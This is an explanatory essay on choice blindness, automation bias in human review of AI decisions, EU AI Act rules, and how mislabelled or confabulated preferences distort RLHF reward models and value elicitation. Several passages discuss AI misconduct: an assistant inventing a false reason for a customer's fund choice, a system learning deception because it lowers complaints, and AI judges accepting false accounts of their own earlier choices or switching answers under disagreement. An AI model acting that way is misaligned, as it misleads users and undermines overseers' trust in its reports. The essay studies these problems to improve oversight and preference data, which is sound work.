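Nobody in these studies received a false account of their own past choice, so the last row of the table is a prediction. The wording of the disclosure would probably matter a great deal. A label such as "written by AI" might change little, because the employee could still believe the note was accurate, but a notice that she had asked for A would directly contradict the note.

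An influence can also pass the disclosure test without being legitimate. In the autocomplete experiments, warnings did not weaken the biased assistant's effect on opinions. An influence may still work after it is disclosed because it offers good reasons, as an honest argument does, or because people can't resist it even when they know about it.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

EU law covers both hidden influence and influence that people know about but can't resist. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies to AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* explains how the European Commission interprets the ban. The Commission approved the guidelines in draft in February 2025 and issued the final version in July. They are not binding,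 and the Commission leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

Using such a technique breaks the law only if it materially distorts someone's behavior, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This must cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission says all of these conditions must be met. It also wants the ban interpreted narrowly, partly because companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

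An AI system can be deceptive under the guidelines even if nobody intended it to deceive, for example if it learned in training that deception improved its results. But the Commission is more lenient toward systems that produce false statements incidentally, especially if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. An assistant that invents "you preferred the lower fees" once, because it has no record of a customer's reasons, would probably be treated leniently. The case against it would be stronger if it had learned to invent such reasons routinely because customers then complained less.

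**Informed decision.** The Commission says that an informed decision requires knowledge of the available options, their risks and benefits, and the AI system's possible effects on the person's behavior. This condition is hard to apply to a supplied rationale, which often arrives after the decision. The assistant put the employee in the wrong fund by filing B, before the note had caused her to decide anything. The note may have later caused her to approve the form or leave her savings in B.

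The Commission uses the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive as a guide to what counts as distorted behavior, and that directive treats keeping a product as a decision. So her staying in B could qualify, and she would have decided without knowing that she had asked for A. If the assistant had filed A and invented only the reason, the note would not have changed her decision at that point, so the ban would not apply even though the note was false.

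**Significant harm** is probably the harder condition to meet. The guidelines cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. They consider how severe and widespread the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the people affected are. They do not list a false belief about one's own reasons as a harm. A year in a slightly worse fund, with a free switch back, would probably not be serious enough. The case would be much stronger if an assistant had put thousands of people near retirement into a risky fund, and its notes had kept them there while they lost their savings.

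This condition leaves a good deal of covert influence outside the ban. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking would not be prohibited, because it is unlikely to cause significant harm.

Consent also matters in the guidelines, but there it means agreeing to an influence one knows about. The Commission's example is a language-learning system that tells users about its subliminal techniques so that they can freely decide whether to accept them. The employee's defense of fund B would not be consent of this kind, because she did not know what the assistant had done.

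The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Article 5(1)(a). The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans apply from December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment does not suspend or delay the earlier prohibitions.

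Consumer law may be more useful to the employee, if it covers her workplace pension, because it does not require significant harm. In November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing this law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, with a new regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). If EU lawmakers adopt it, the Commission will also need a new reference point for deciding when an AI system has distorted someone's behavior.

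## Whether an overseer's explanation shows that a decision was reviewed

Just as a pension provider can't treat a customer's explanation as proof of consent, an organization can't treat a staff member's explanation as proof of review. Many organizations let an AI system recommend a decision and require a person to approve it, often with a written reason. But people can write reasons for decisions they never made. Suppose a caseworker at a benefits agency reads a claim for disability support, sees that the AI recommends refusal, approves the refusal and writes "the medical evidence is too old". If the claimant appeals, the agency may offer that sentence as proof that a person judged the case, even though the caseworker could have written it without doing so.

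A caseworker's note explaining a refusal would look the same in each of three cases. She may have studied the claim and concluded that it should fail. She may have wanted to grant it until she saw the AI's recommendation and went along with it. Or she may have decided to grant it, but the system recorded a refusal, which she later confirmed and explained as her own decision.

### Deferring and misremembering

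A caseworker defers when she gives up her own judgment, or never forms one, because of what the AI recommends. She may know she is deferring, and deferring can be sensible if the AI is usually right. Researchers call excessive deference automation bias. A caseworker who misremembers accepts a false record of her own judgment, as people do in swap experiments. Nobody has persuaded her to change her mind, and she doesn't know there is anything to reconsider.

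| Field | Deferring to advice | Misremembering one's own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A radiologist thinks a scan is clear but reports a tumor because the AI marked one | She reports a clear scan, the software files "tumor", and she signs and explains that finding |
| Public administration | A caseworker wants to grant a claim but refuses it on the AI's advice | She grants it, the system records a refusal, and she defends the refusal |
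| Software | A programmer doubts a change to the code but approves it because an AI reviewer found no fault | He rejects the change, the tool logs an approval, and he explains why the change was safe |
| Military | An analyst thinks an aircraft is friendly but labels it hostile on the AI's advice | She labels it friendly, the report says "hostile", and she justifies that to her commander |

The two problems need different remedies. Training the caseworker to question the AI won't help her question a record she believes is hers, and an accurate record won't stop her from deferring to the AI.

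Asking a caseworker whether the AI influenced her may not reveal much. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, AI advice that came with reasons swayed moral judgments about as much as a human majority did. The paper also discusses a 2023 study in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice but underestimated its effect on them. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its recommendation, so a caseworker who copies the explanation may record a reason that played no part in her decision or the model's recommendation.

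### Cadets and eyewitnesses

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured how much 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, deferred to advice. Each cadet saw ten pictures of aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each plane belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst. They saw a reminder of their first answer and could keep or change it. The advice was right about half the time. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

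In the easier rounds, the picture showed enough for people to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages understate deference because they are based on totals (516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for the public) about as large as the number of easy rounds with any AI advice, right or wrong. When Kahn and colleagues analyzed only the rounds with wrong advice, they used a statistical model that estimated the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

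The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets more discerning. But the cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds. The public identified 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answers. The two groups still differed after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, although five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

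Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because they counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. Taken literally, the counts would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations, but many of those cadets had probably already given the right answer and kept it.

A caseworker who often overrules the AI hasn't shown that she reviews claims carefully, because she may be rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

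The West Point experiment couldn't test whether people misremember their first answer, because the researchers reminded them of it before they gave a final one. Recording the first answer also let the researchers measure deference. With only final answers, they couldn't have distinguished a cadet who switched to "enemy" from one who had thought so from the start.

*Choice Blindness in a Military Setting* (2026), published online in *Human Factors* in April, discusses misremembering and examines the impact of choice blindness in applied military contexts.

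Eyewitness researchers have measured how often people notice that a judgment of fact has been swapped. Such judgments are closer to an overseer's work than preferences between faces are. In some of these experiments, people watch films of staged crimes and pick the culprit from a lineup, and the researchers then swap the face they picked. Sauerland (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, describes an experiment in which 39.8% of participants still hadn't detected the swap when they filled in a questionnaire afterward. Witnesses who had identified the right person were more likely to have detected it by then. If the same is true of caseworkers, those who read a claim carelessly would be more likely both to misjudge it and to accept a false record of their judgment.

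### What people write when they accept bad advice

There is little direct evidence on how professionals justify wrong AI advice, and the closest recent experiment used students. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students in an American data science course each wrote a short research proposal, then received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. Four were sound, and the other four had deliberate flaws, such as a fabricated theory with fictitious references or an illogical interpretation of possible results. In the main comparison, 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a reason for each decision.

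The students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. The two groups accepted similar shares of the sound ones (86% and 81%). So requiring reasons can improve a review. But a written reason doesn't necessarily show that the review was good, because about a third of the suggestions that these students accepted and justified were flawed.

The students' reasons for accepting flawed suggestions were mostly vague, such as "worth adding" or "stronger evidence". Some relied on a general rule, like the student who accepted fabricated support because "extra evidence always nice". Others repeated the AI's claim that a change would improve the flow. Ten of the 64 students accepted all eight suggestions. They typically took about two minutes to make and justify their decisions, while the rest took about five.

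Some reasons were much better evidence of a review than others. Most students who rejected the illogical interpretation correctly explained what was wrong with it, which is hard to do without thinking about it. But some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion, which they could have done without much thought.

Professionals know more about their work than these students did, and they may have to answer for mistakes. They may also fill in the same box a hundred times a week. The caseworker's reason, "the medical evidence is too old", is more specific than "worth adding", but if the AI's recommendation gave that reason, she could have repeated it without opening the file.

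### The duty under Article 14

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits and many used in medical devices. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and ordinary programming assistants are not usually high-risk.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk AI system must be supplied to its users in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limitations, detect malfunctions, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the AI Act calls automation bias. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

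That wording covers deferring but not misremembering, although a system that recorded the wrong decision would presumably count as malfunctioning. It also calls for awareness of automation bias, but a caseworker can be well aware of the bias and still defer.

Evidence is mixed on whether warning people about swaps helps them notice one. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, warned participants detected swapped identifications earlier, but not more often. In Vogel's online face experiment, warned participants missed fewer than half as many swaps as unwarned participants. But they knew exactly what to look for, which a caseworker would not learn from general training on automation bias.

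The duties in Article 14 don't apply yet. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment, they start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as benefits decisions, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but providers and public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to make systems intended for those authorities comply.

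The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated by its research service in October 2026) attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing technical standards. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

A standard for good oversight would be hard to write. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is difficult to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognize automation bias, and that compliance tests are likely to be complex. An agency might be tempted to count written reasons instead, because that is easy.

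Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration and border control. This protects against one person's carelessness, but both people can still defer to the AI's match if they start from it.

### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

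The agency could hide the AI's recommendation until the caseworker has entered her own decision and reasons. She might write, "Grant. The hospital letter from March confirms that she can't stand for long." The system would store this entry where neither she nor the AI could change it. If she later switched to a refusal, she would have to explain why.

This record would help when people misremember their decisions, because anyone could compare the final decision with the first one. It has to be a separate copy, because the swaps in the survey experiments altered the only record people could see.

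The record would also make the details of her explanation more useful as evidence. If she mentions the hospital letter before reading the AI's recommendation, that suggests she opened the file, whereas afterwards she may only be repeating what the AI said. She could still have used another AI tool. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, 59 of the 129 students said they had used AI on their first drafts, mostly to improve the writing.

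It is less clear that people defer less when they record a judgment before seeing the advice. Everyone in the West Point experiment gave an answer first, and some still switched to wrong advice they could have checked. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether answering first reduced deference. Tao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged AI suggestions more critically when the suggestions came after a delay or only on request.

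The rule would add time to every claim, and a caseworker in a hurry could type "grant" each time and wait for the AI's answer. The agency could detect this by looking for first judgments that contain no facts from the file, or for a caseworker who changes their judgment whenever the AI disagrees.

### Feedback on reasons the reviewer wrote

The AI could comment on the caseworker's reasoning instead of recommending a decision. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches in a study of 21 people using a simulated trading platform. Participants chose funds for an imaginary investor, a cautious 40-year-old with about ten years to invest. One assistant recommended funds. The other asked participants to explain the changes they planned, then added its feedback to their explanation in bold.

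The feedback fit better with people's own thinking and led to slightly better portfolios. The recommendations took less effort to use and gave people more new ideas. Participants were evenly split on which assistant they preferred. The difference in outcomes is only suggestive, because the study had so few participants and the task has no single right answer. Reicherts and colleagues also cite a study in which pilots over-relied on AI less often when it supported them throughout a decision than when it gave them a recommendation.

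For the benefits agency, feedback of this kind could point out that the caseworker hadn't mentioned a second medical report, while leaving the decision to her. But if she merges the comments into her note, it will contain AI-supplied reasons as well as her own. Participants in *The AI Memory Gap* often couldn't tell the two apart after a week, so the agency would also need to keep her original version.

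### Planting swaps as an audit

To find out whether caseworkers check their records, the agency could occasionally show a caseworker the opposite of the decision she had entered, ask her to confirm and explain it, and restore the real decision before anyone acted on it. This would test whether caseworkers misremember their decisions. To test whether they defer to recommendations, the agency would have to plant wrong ones, as the experiments with cadets and students did.

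Suppose each caseworker has a 9% chance of catching any given swap, the rate Wu found among people comparing chatbot answers. The chance of missing four swaps in a row is then 0.91⁴, or about 0.69, and the chance of missing 20 in a row is 0.91²⁰, or about 0.15.

If the agency plants four swaps per person, it should therefore expect about seven in ten caseworkers to miss all four. Missing all four would still be evidence that someone isn't a good checker, because a person who catches half of all swaps would do that only about 6% of the time. But it would hardly distinguish someone who catches 9% of swaps from someone who never catches any. Even missing 20 out of 20 wouldn't show that a caseworker never catches swaps, since one who catches 14% of them would miss all 20 about 5% of the time.

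These figures assume that all caseworkers are equally likely to catch a swap. In Wu's experiment, 39 of 50 people (78%) missed all four swaps, compared with the calculation's prediction of about 34. A result at least that high would occur by chance about one time in ten, so it is only weak evidence that people differed. Strandberg and colleagues also found wide differences between people in their political survey.

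These differences matter a great deal for longer audits. In the table, average detection is about 9% in every row, and the last two rows also match the 78% in Wu's experiment.

| Assumption about caseworkers | Miss all 4 swaps | Miss all 20 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone catches 9% | 69% | 15% |
| 28% of them catch about a third, and the rest catch none | 78% | 72% |
| Ability varies smoothly, with many people near zero and a few much higher | 78% | 59% |

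Even if 60% of an agency's staff missed all 20 swaps when it had expected 15% to, the average detection rate could be exactly what it had assumed, with a few people making most of the catches. Those people would be good candidates for checking the most serious cases.

The calculation also assumes that catching one swap doesn't affect the chance of catching the next. But participants in Grassi and colleagues' study became more likely to report swaps after the first one, so an audit that planted swaps close together could make caseworkers look more alert than they are on an ordinary day. Spreading the swaps out would take time. If the agency altered one decision in 100, a caseworker would have to make 2,000 decisions to encounter 20 swaps.

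The audit is therefore better suited to measuring a whole office than one person. Four swaps for each of 50 caseworkers would make 200, the same number as in Wu's experiment. That was enough to estimate the average detection rate there at between about 6% and 14%, though the true uncertainty is somewhat larger if people differ in how often they detect swaps.

A caseworker who confirms a swapped decision may have noticed the change and assumed a supervisor had made it. The agency could give her a button reading "This isn't what I decided" and ask her later which decisions had looked wrong. It could also compare her explanation with her first notes, since some of Wu's participants gave reasons that fit their original choice without reporting the swap. The claimant would receive the same wrong refusal whether or not the caseworker noticed the swap. But a caseworker who noticed and kept quiet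 needs an easier way to object, while one who missed it needs to see her original decision beside the final one.

Audit results would also depend on how much staff trust the system, just as trust in the experimenter affected reporting in Marchant and colleagues' work. Caseworkers who learn that their employer sometimes alters their decisions may check them more carefully for a while. They could also start blaming the audit for their own mistakes, so the agency would need an unaltered copy of each original decision to show whether the audit had changed it.

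## What swapped choices mean for learning preferences from people

AI developers train their models on comparisons like those in Wu's experiment, where people picked the better of two chatbot answers. The swap experiments raise the worry that raters might not stand by the preferences they report. For another form of preference elicitation, researchers have built systems in which an AI drafts a statement of someone's values and asks them to approve it. The worry there is that people might approve values they don't hold.

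### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Suppose the employee's pension provider wants an assistant that explains its funds well. It could use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It would first train a language model on examples of good explanations, then show people two answers to the same question and have them pick the better one. It would use their choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the preference datasets available for analysis typically contain only the question, the answers and a label for the winner.

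Reward models commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, called the margin. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives high probabilities to the choices raters made.

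Suppose 80% of people truly prefer answer A. With enough labels, the fitted margin will be the value at which the formula gives 80%, ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Now suppose a software fault flips a share e of the labels at random. Labels for A will come from people who prefer A and whose labels were not flipped, 0.8 × (1 − e), and from people who prefer B and whose labels were flipped, 0.2 × e, for a total of 0.8 − 0.6e. If e is 0.3, 62% of the labels favor A. A still scores higher, but the margin falls to ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49, roughly a third of its original size.

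### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Wu measured this effect by training reward models on a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons, with up to half of the labels flipped at random. Wu then tested how well the models predicted raters' choices on 8,552 other comparisons with intact labels. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average margin halved when 16.3% of the training labels were flipped, and for a model with two billion, it halved at 32.6%. In the worked example, the margin would halve at about 22%.

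Accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scored the raters' choice higher, fell much more slowly. The last column shows the drop in accuracy for the smaller model, which started at about 67%.

| Labels flipped | Labels favoring A in the example | Margin in the example | Accuracy lost in Wu's smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 | – |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 0.9 points |
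| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

A developer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice that a tenth of the labels were wrong. With 10% of the labels flipped, the model ranked about 11% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the intact labels. About 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so most of the changes canceled out in the accuracy figure. Some of the rankings would probably have changed with any small difference in the training data.

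Flipped labels shrink the margins of the clearest preferences by the largest proportion, so the developer can't restore the scores by multiplying them all by the same number. When 95% of people prefer A, flipping 30% of the labels cuts the margin from 2.94 to 0.75. With the same share flipped, the margin for an answer that 80% prefer is 0.49, so the scores barely distinguish a near-universal preference from a weaker one. A weak signal also leaves more room for irrelevant features, such as length, to affect the scores. The correlation between length and score was 0.16 in Wu's clean model and 0.29 with 30% of the labels flipped.

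Wu then had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and used a clean model to grade their choices. The model trained with half the labels flipped did no better than choosing at random, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. But it gave its chosen answers higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, so a developer without a clean model for comparison could have thought the selection was working.

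One result is harder to explain. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal nearly disappeared, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. The formula suggests the opposite, because reversing a preference that 95% of people share should move the margin much further than reversing one that 55% share. Wu argues that pairs with small margins contribute more to what a reward model learns, but that explanation needs a direct test before anyone relies on it.

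Random errors can't change the winner in the worked example unless they affect at least half of the labels, but errors in one direction can change it at a lower rate. If 40% of the people who prefer A mistakenly label B as better, perhaps because B is longer, and nobody makes the opposite mistake, A gets 48% of the labels and loses. Collecting more labels would then make the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

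Large errors have also gone unnoticed in practice. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of rated AI answers. People found the bug months after the dataset's release, and only by inspecting the data by hand. Correcting it changed which answer counted as preferred in nearly half of the examples.

### What the raters in Wu's experiment did

Each of Wu's 50 raters compared 20 pairs of short chatbot answers. After ten of the choices, the raters wrote their reasons on a page that showed only one answer. On four of those ten pages, Wu had replaced the answer they chose with the one they rejected.

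Raters left 91% of the 200 swaps unreported. Of the 39 raters who reported none, nine described the swaps in a questionnaire after the task, so some raters probably noticed swaps without reporting them. The rule for counting reports was also strict, excluding cases where a rater criticized the displayed answer without saying they had picked the other one.

AI models sorted the written reasons by the answer they matched, and Wu checked the results.

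| What the rater wrote | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Said it was the wrong answer | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| A reason that matched the swapped-in answer | 42 (21%) | "It provides a clear list of steps", when only the swapped-in answer had a list |
| A reason that matched the original answer | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus that only the original answer contained |
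| A reason too vague to trace | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

The 42 reasons that matched the swapped-in answer are the clearest cases of confabulation. The 69 that matched the original answer are more ambiguous, because those raters may have noticed the swap and described the answer they had chosen, or may have written from memory without reading the page closely. Wu presents them as the first evidence of implicit detection in text, but many of the pension savers did much the same in 2013.

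### Why the unreported swaps did not corrupt any labels

Raters missed 91% of swaps, but the software had recorded each rater's choice before showing them the swapped answer. The swaps therefore didn't change any labels, and a reward model trained on those choices would have learned from the answers people really picked. This means the 91% can't be used as the e in the worked example. It also can't be combined with the finding that a reward model loses half its signal when a sixth to a third of its labels are wrong to show that choice blindness is ruining RLHF.

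Wu writes that people who notice a swap and don't object "produce the same corrupted training signal" as people who miss it. That would be true if a system changed the label first and then relied on the rater to correct it. For example, if a fault flipped 10% of the provider's labels and raters reviewed them all but caught only 9% of the flips, 9.1% of the labels would still be wrong. The review would be nearly useless, but the errors would come from the fault, not the raters.

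Accepting a swap might also affect what a rater chooses later, as it did in the 2013 face experiment. Wu showed raters each pair only once, so we can't tell from the results whether this happened. Researchers could find out by giving raters the same pairs a week later and comparing their choices on the swapped pairs with their choices on the rest.

An AI's suggestions are more likely to distort labels when people see them before making up their minds. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. People who saw an AI's suggested labels adopted so many of them that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. They didn't work faster, but in most versions of the experiment they felt more confident.

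When Schroeder and colleagues graded the AI against these labels, it scored higher than it did against labels from people who had worked alone, because the suggestions had made these labels more like the AI's own. A rater who sees an AI's verdict before choosing the better of two answers could be influenced in the same way, although that task differs from choosing a theme. Such deference would change the label itself.

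### Written reasons and close calls

Wu's experiment is better evidence of a problem with written reasons, which some researchers now use to train AI. A label shows which answer a rater preferred but not why. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely ask what this means. A rater preferred the longer one and explained that the other sounded "a little snarky" and dismissive for asking the user to rephrase the question in English. From the label alone, it would be easy to conclude that the rater wanted more detail.

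Bell and colleagues use a language model to turn thousands of such reasons into general principles for an AI to follow. If a rater picked the answer without a list but gave the reason "it provides a clear list of steps", the model could derive a principle that contradicts the rater's choice. Ordinary rating work has no hidden swaps, but people can give false reasons without them, as the stocking shoppers did.

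The researchers have a partial safeguard. They score the principles that come from raters' reasons by how well each one predicts which answers people preferred, and keep the best ones. This should remove reasons unrelated to people's choices, but it would not remove a false reason that correlates with the real one. If friendly answers also tend to be longer, a principle favoring length could predict choices that people made because of the tone.

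Wu's results also suggest, less directly, that many of the raters' preferences were weak. Their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Many pairs were probably hard to choose between, and someone who barely prefers one answer has little reason to object to the other. But raters didn't say how much better their chosen answer was, so Wu couldn't test whether they caught more swaps when their preferences were strong. The photograph and political experiments provide better evidence that people do.

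### AI models as judges

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that human feedback may become less important as models learn more from tasks with checkable answers and from feedback written by other AI models. But no program can check, for example, whether a reply to a grieving customer is kind enough, and the researchers point out that developers still rely on people's preferences for safety training, personalization and evaluation.

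Wu tested fifteen AI models as replacements for human raters. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash, and several Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. They date from 2024 and 2025, and several were small and cheap even then, so current models may do better.

Each of fifteen models chose between two answers and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told it that it had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 once called an answer "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised the same answer as focused and clear after Wu told it that it had chosen that one.

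The models had an advantage over the human raters because their first reply was still in the text they were working from. When Wu had them first state a choice without reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1 going from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected it almost every time, so the abstract's statement that blindness surges to over 50% does not apply to AI judges in general.

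Open disagreement changed the models' choices far more often than a false record did. When Wu correctly described a model's choice but said the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider, the median switching rate was 91.4% across thirteen models. A coding error spoiled the test for the other two. These judges could usually identify what they had chosen, but they switched when someone disagreed.

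Wu also reports that models accepted a false record more easily when their preference was "weak", meaning that the model's choice disagreed with the human label in the dataset. A model can disagree with people and still have a strong preference, so the result doesn't establish that the strength of the preference made the difference.

AI judges can also choose different answers from the people they replace. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them, and the other did not. When the personalized answers were written with ordinary instructions for using those facts, people preferred them 38.7% of the time and the other answers 41.9% of the time. AI judges picked the personalized answers substantially more often than people did. An AI judge without special training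 correctly predicted people's clear preferences only 59.6% of the time.

### Statements of values that an AI drafts

Choosing between answers expresses people's values indirectly, so some researchers have an AI ask people about their values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes an early system in which GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans about how a chatbot should answer one of three contentious questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 asked what they would pay attention to in such a situation, and sometimes asked about their own past choices or people they admired.

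GPT-4 then drafted a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. People could edit the card until they were satisfied. 97% of participants ended up with a card, and even someone who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder" could get one. Afterward, 89.1% of participants felt the process had represented them well.

Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the character had become wiser. The researchers used the answers to decide which values an AI should follow in which situations. But they had instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story could sway people. They could test this by giving half the participants a story in which the character moves in the opposite direction.

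More recent systems can work without an interview. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with an AI companion about their daily lives for about a month. An AI then used the chats to predict how each person would answer a 57-question survey about values, and explained every prediction. Its predictions exactly matched people's answers 30.1% of the time, and were within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time.

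One man rated the importance to him of a secure and stable country as 5 out of 6. The AI predicted 2 because he had never mentioned the subject. After reading its explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, since the AI wrongly inferred indifference from his silence and its fluent explanation made him doubt his own answer.

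But sometimes an AI's account can help people understand themselves. A woman in the same study had given 5 for caring about nature, and the AI predicted 2. She thought this was partly fair, because she cared a lot but did little about it. She could explain what the AI had got right and what it had missed, whereas the man seems to have just accepted its version. If a researcher recorded only whether they agreed with the AI, their responses would look much the same.

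### Why a high approval rate is not enough

Suppose an AI drafts statements of values for 100 people, and 89 of them approve. All 100 drafts might be accurate, with 11 people objecting to the wording. Or only 70 might be accurate. If people approve 95% of the accurate drafts and 75% of the inaccurate ones, the approval rate is still 89%, but about a quarter of the approved drafts are wrong. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the approval rate unless they also know how often people approve a wrong draft.

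This could happen often, because writers frequently preferred AI paragraphs that overstated their opinions, and most values on a card are easy to like. If the provider's assistant drafts "You value low fees" for the employee, she will probably approve it, but she would probably also approve "You value ethical investments" or "You value steady growth". Her approval would show that she has nothing against low fees, but not that they matter more to her than the alternatives.

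One of Klingefjord and colleagues' results could be a sign of this problem. They showed participants cards describing values from other people's interviews and asked which values would be wise to apply to the question the participants themselves had discussed. Participants picked 38.2% of the cards from interviews about that question and 38.3% of those from interviews about different ones. The researchers conclude that the values generalize well to new situations. But cards too vague to guide anyone would produce the same result. The way the researchers selected the cards might also explain it, since they had picked ones that resembled each participant's own.

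People's comparisons of whole sets of principles have a similar weakness. Participants overwhelmingly preferred the principles that Bell and colleagues derived from people's reasons and values to a set derived from labels alone. That helps in choosing between the two sets, but people can like principles that misstate why the original raters chose as they did.

### Checking what people say they want

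Developers can check elicited preferences in three ways that catch different errors. They can repeat questions, include drafts they know to be wrong, and ask people for their criteria before showing them anything.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | Answers that change from one occasion to the next | A false answer the person has come to believe |
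| Deliberately wrong drafts | A tendency to approve almost anything | Errors that are subtler than the planted ones |
| Criteria first | Values or reasons that the AI added | Criteria that people state but don't follow |

In the study of personalized answers, ten people judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier judgments. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called that answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few judgments, that difference could be due to chance.

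The 68% figure allows a second interpretation of the worked example. Someone who prefers A on 80% of occasions would give the same answer twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). So when 80% of labels favor A, most people might firmly prefer it, or everyone might waver but lean toward it. The labels would look the same in both cases, and only asking the same people again could show the difference.

The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on clear preferences, which left 291 of 821 judgments. This makes the data more reliable but ignores weak preferences that may still be real. If people slightly prefer shorter explanations of pension funds, the provider should probably write shorter ones.

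Other kinds of judgment may be steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were and later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Staying within one point is a more lenient standard than preferring the same answer, though, because a one-point change on a preference scale can turn a slight preference into a tie.

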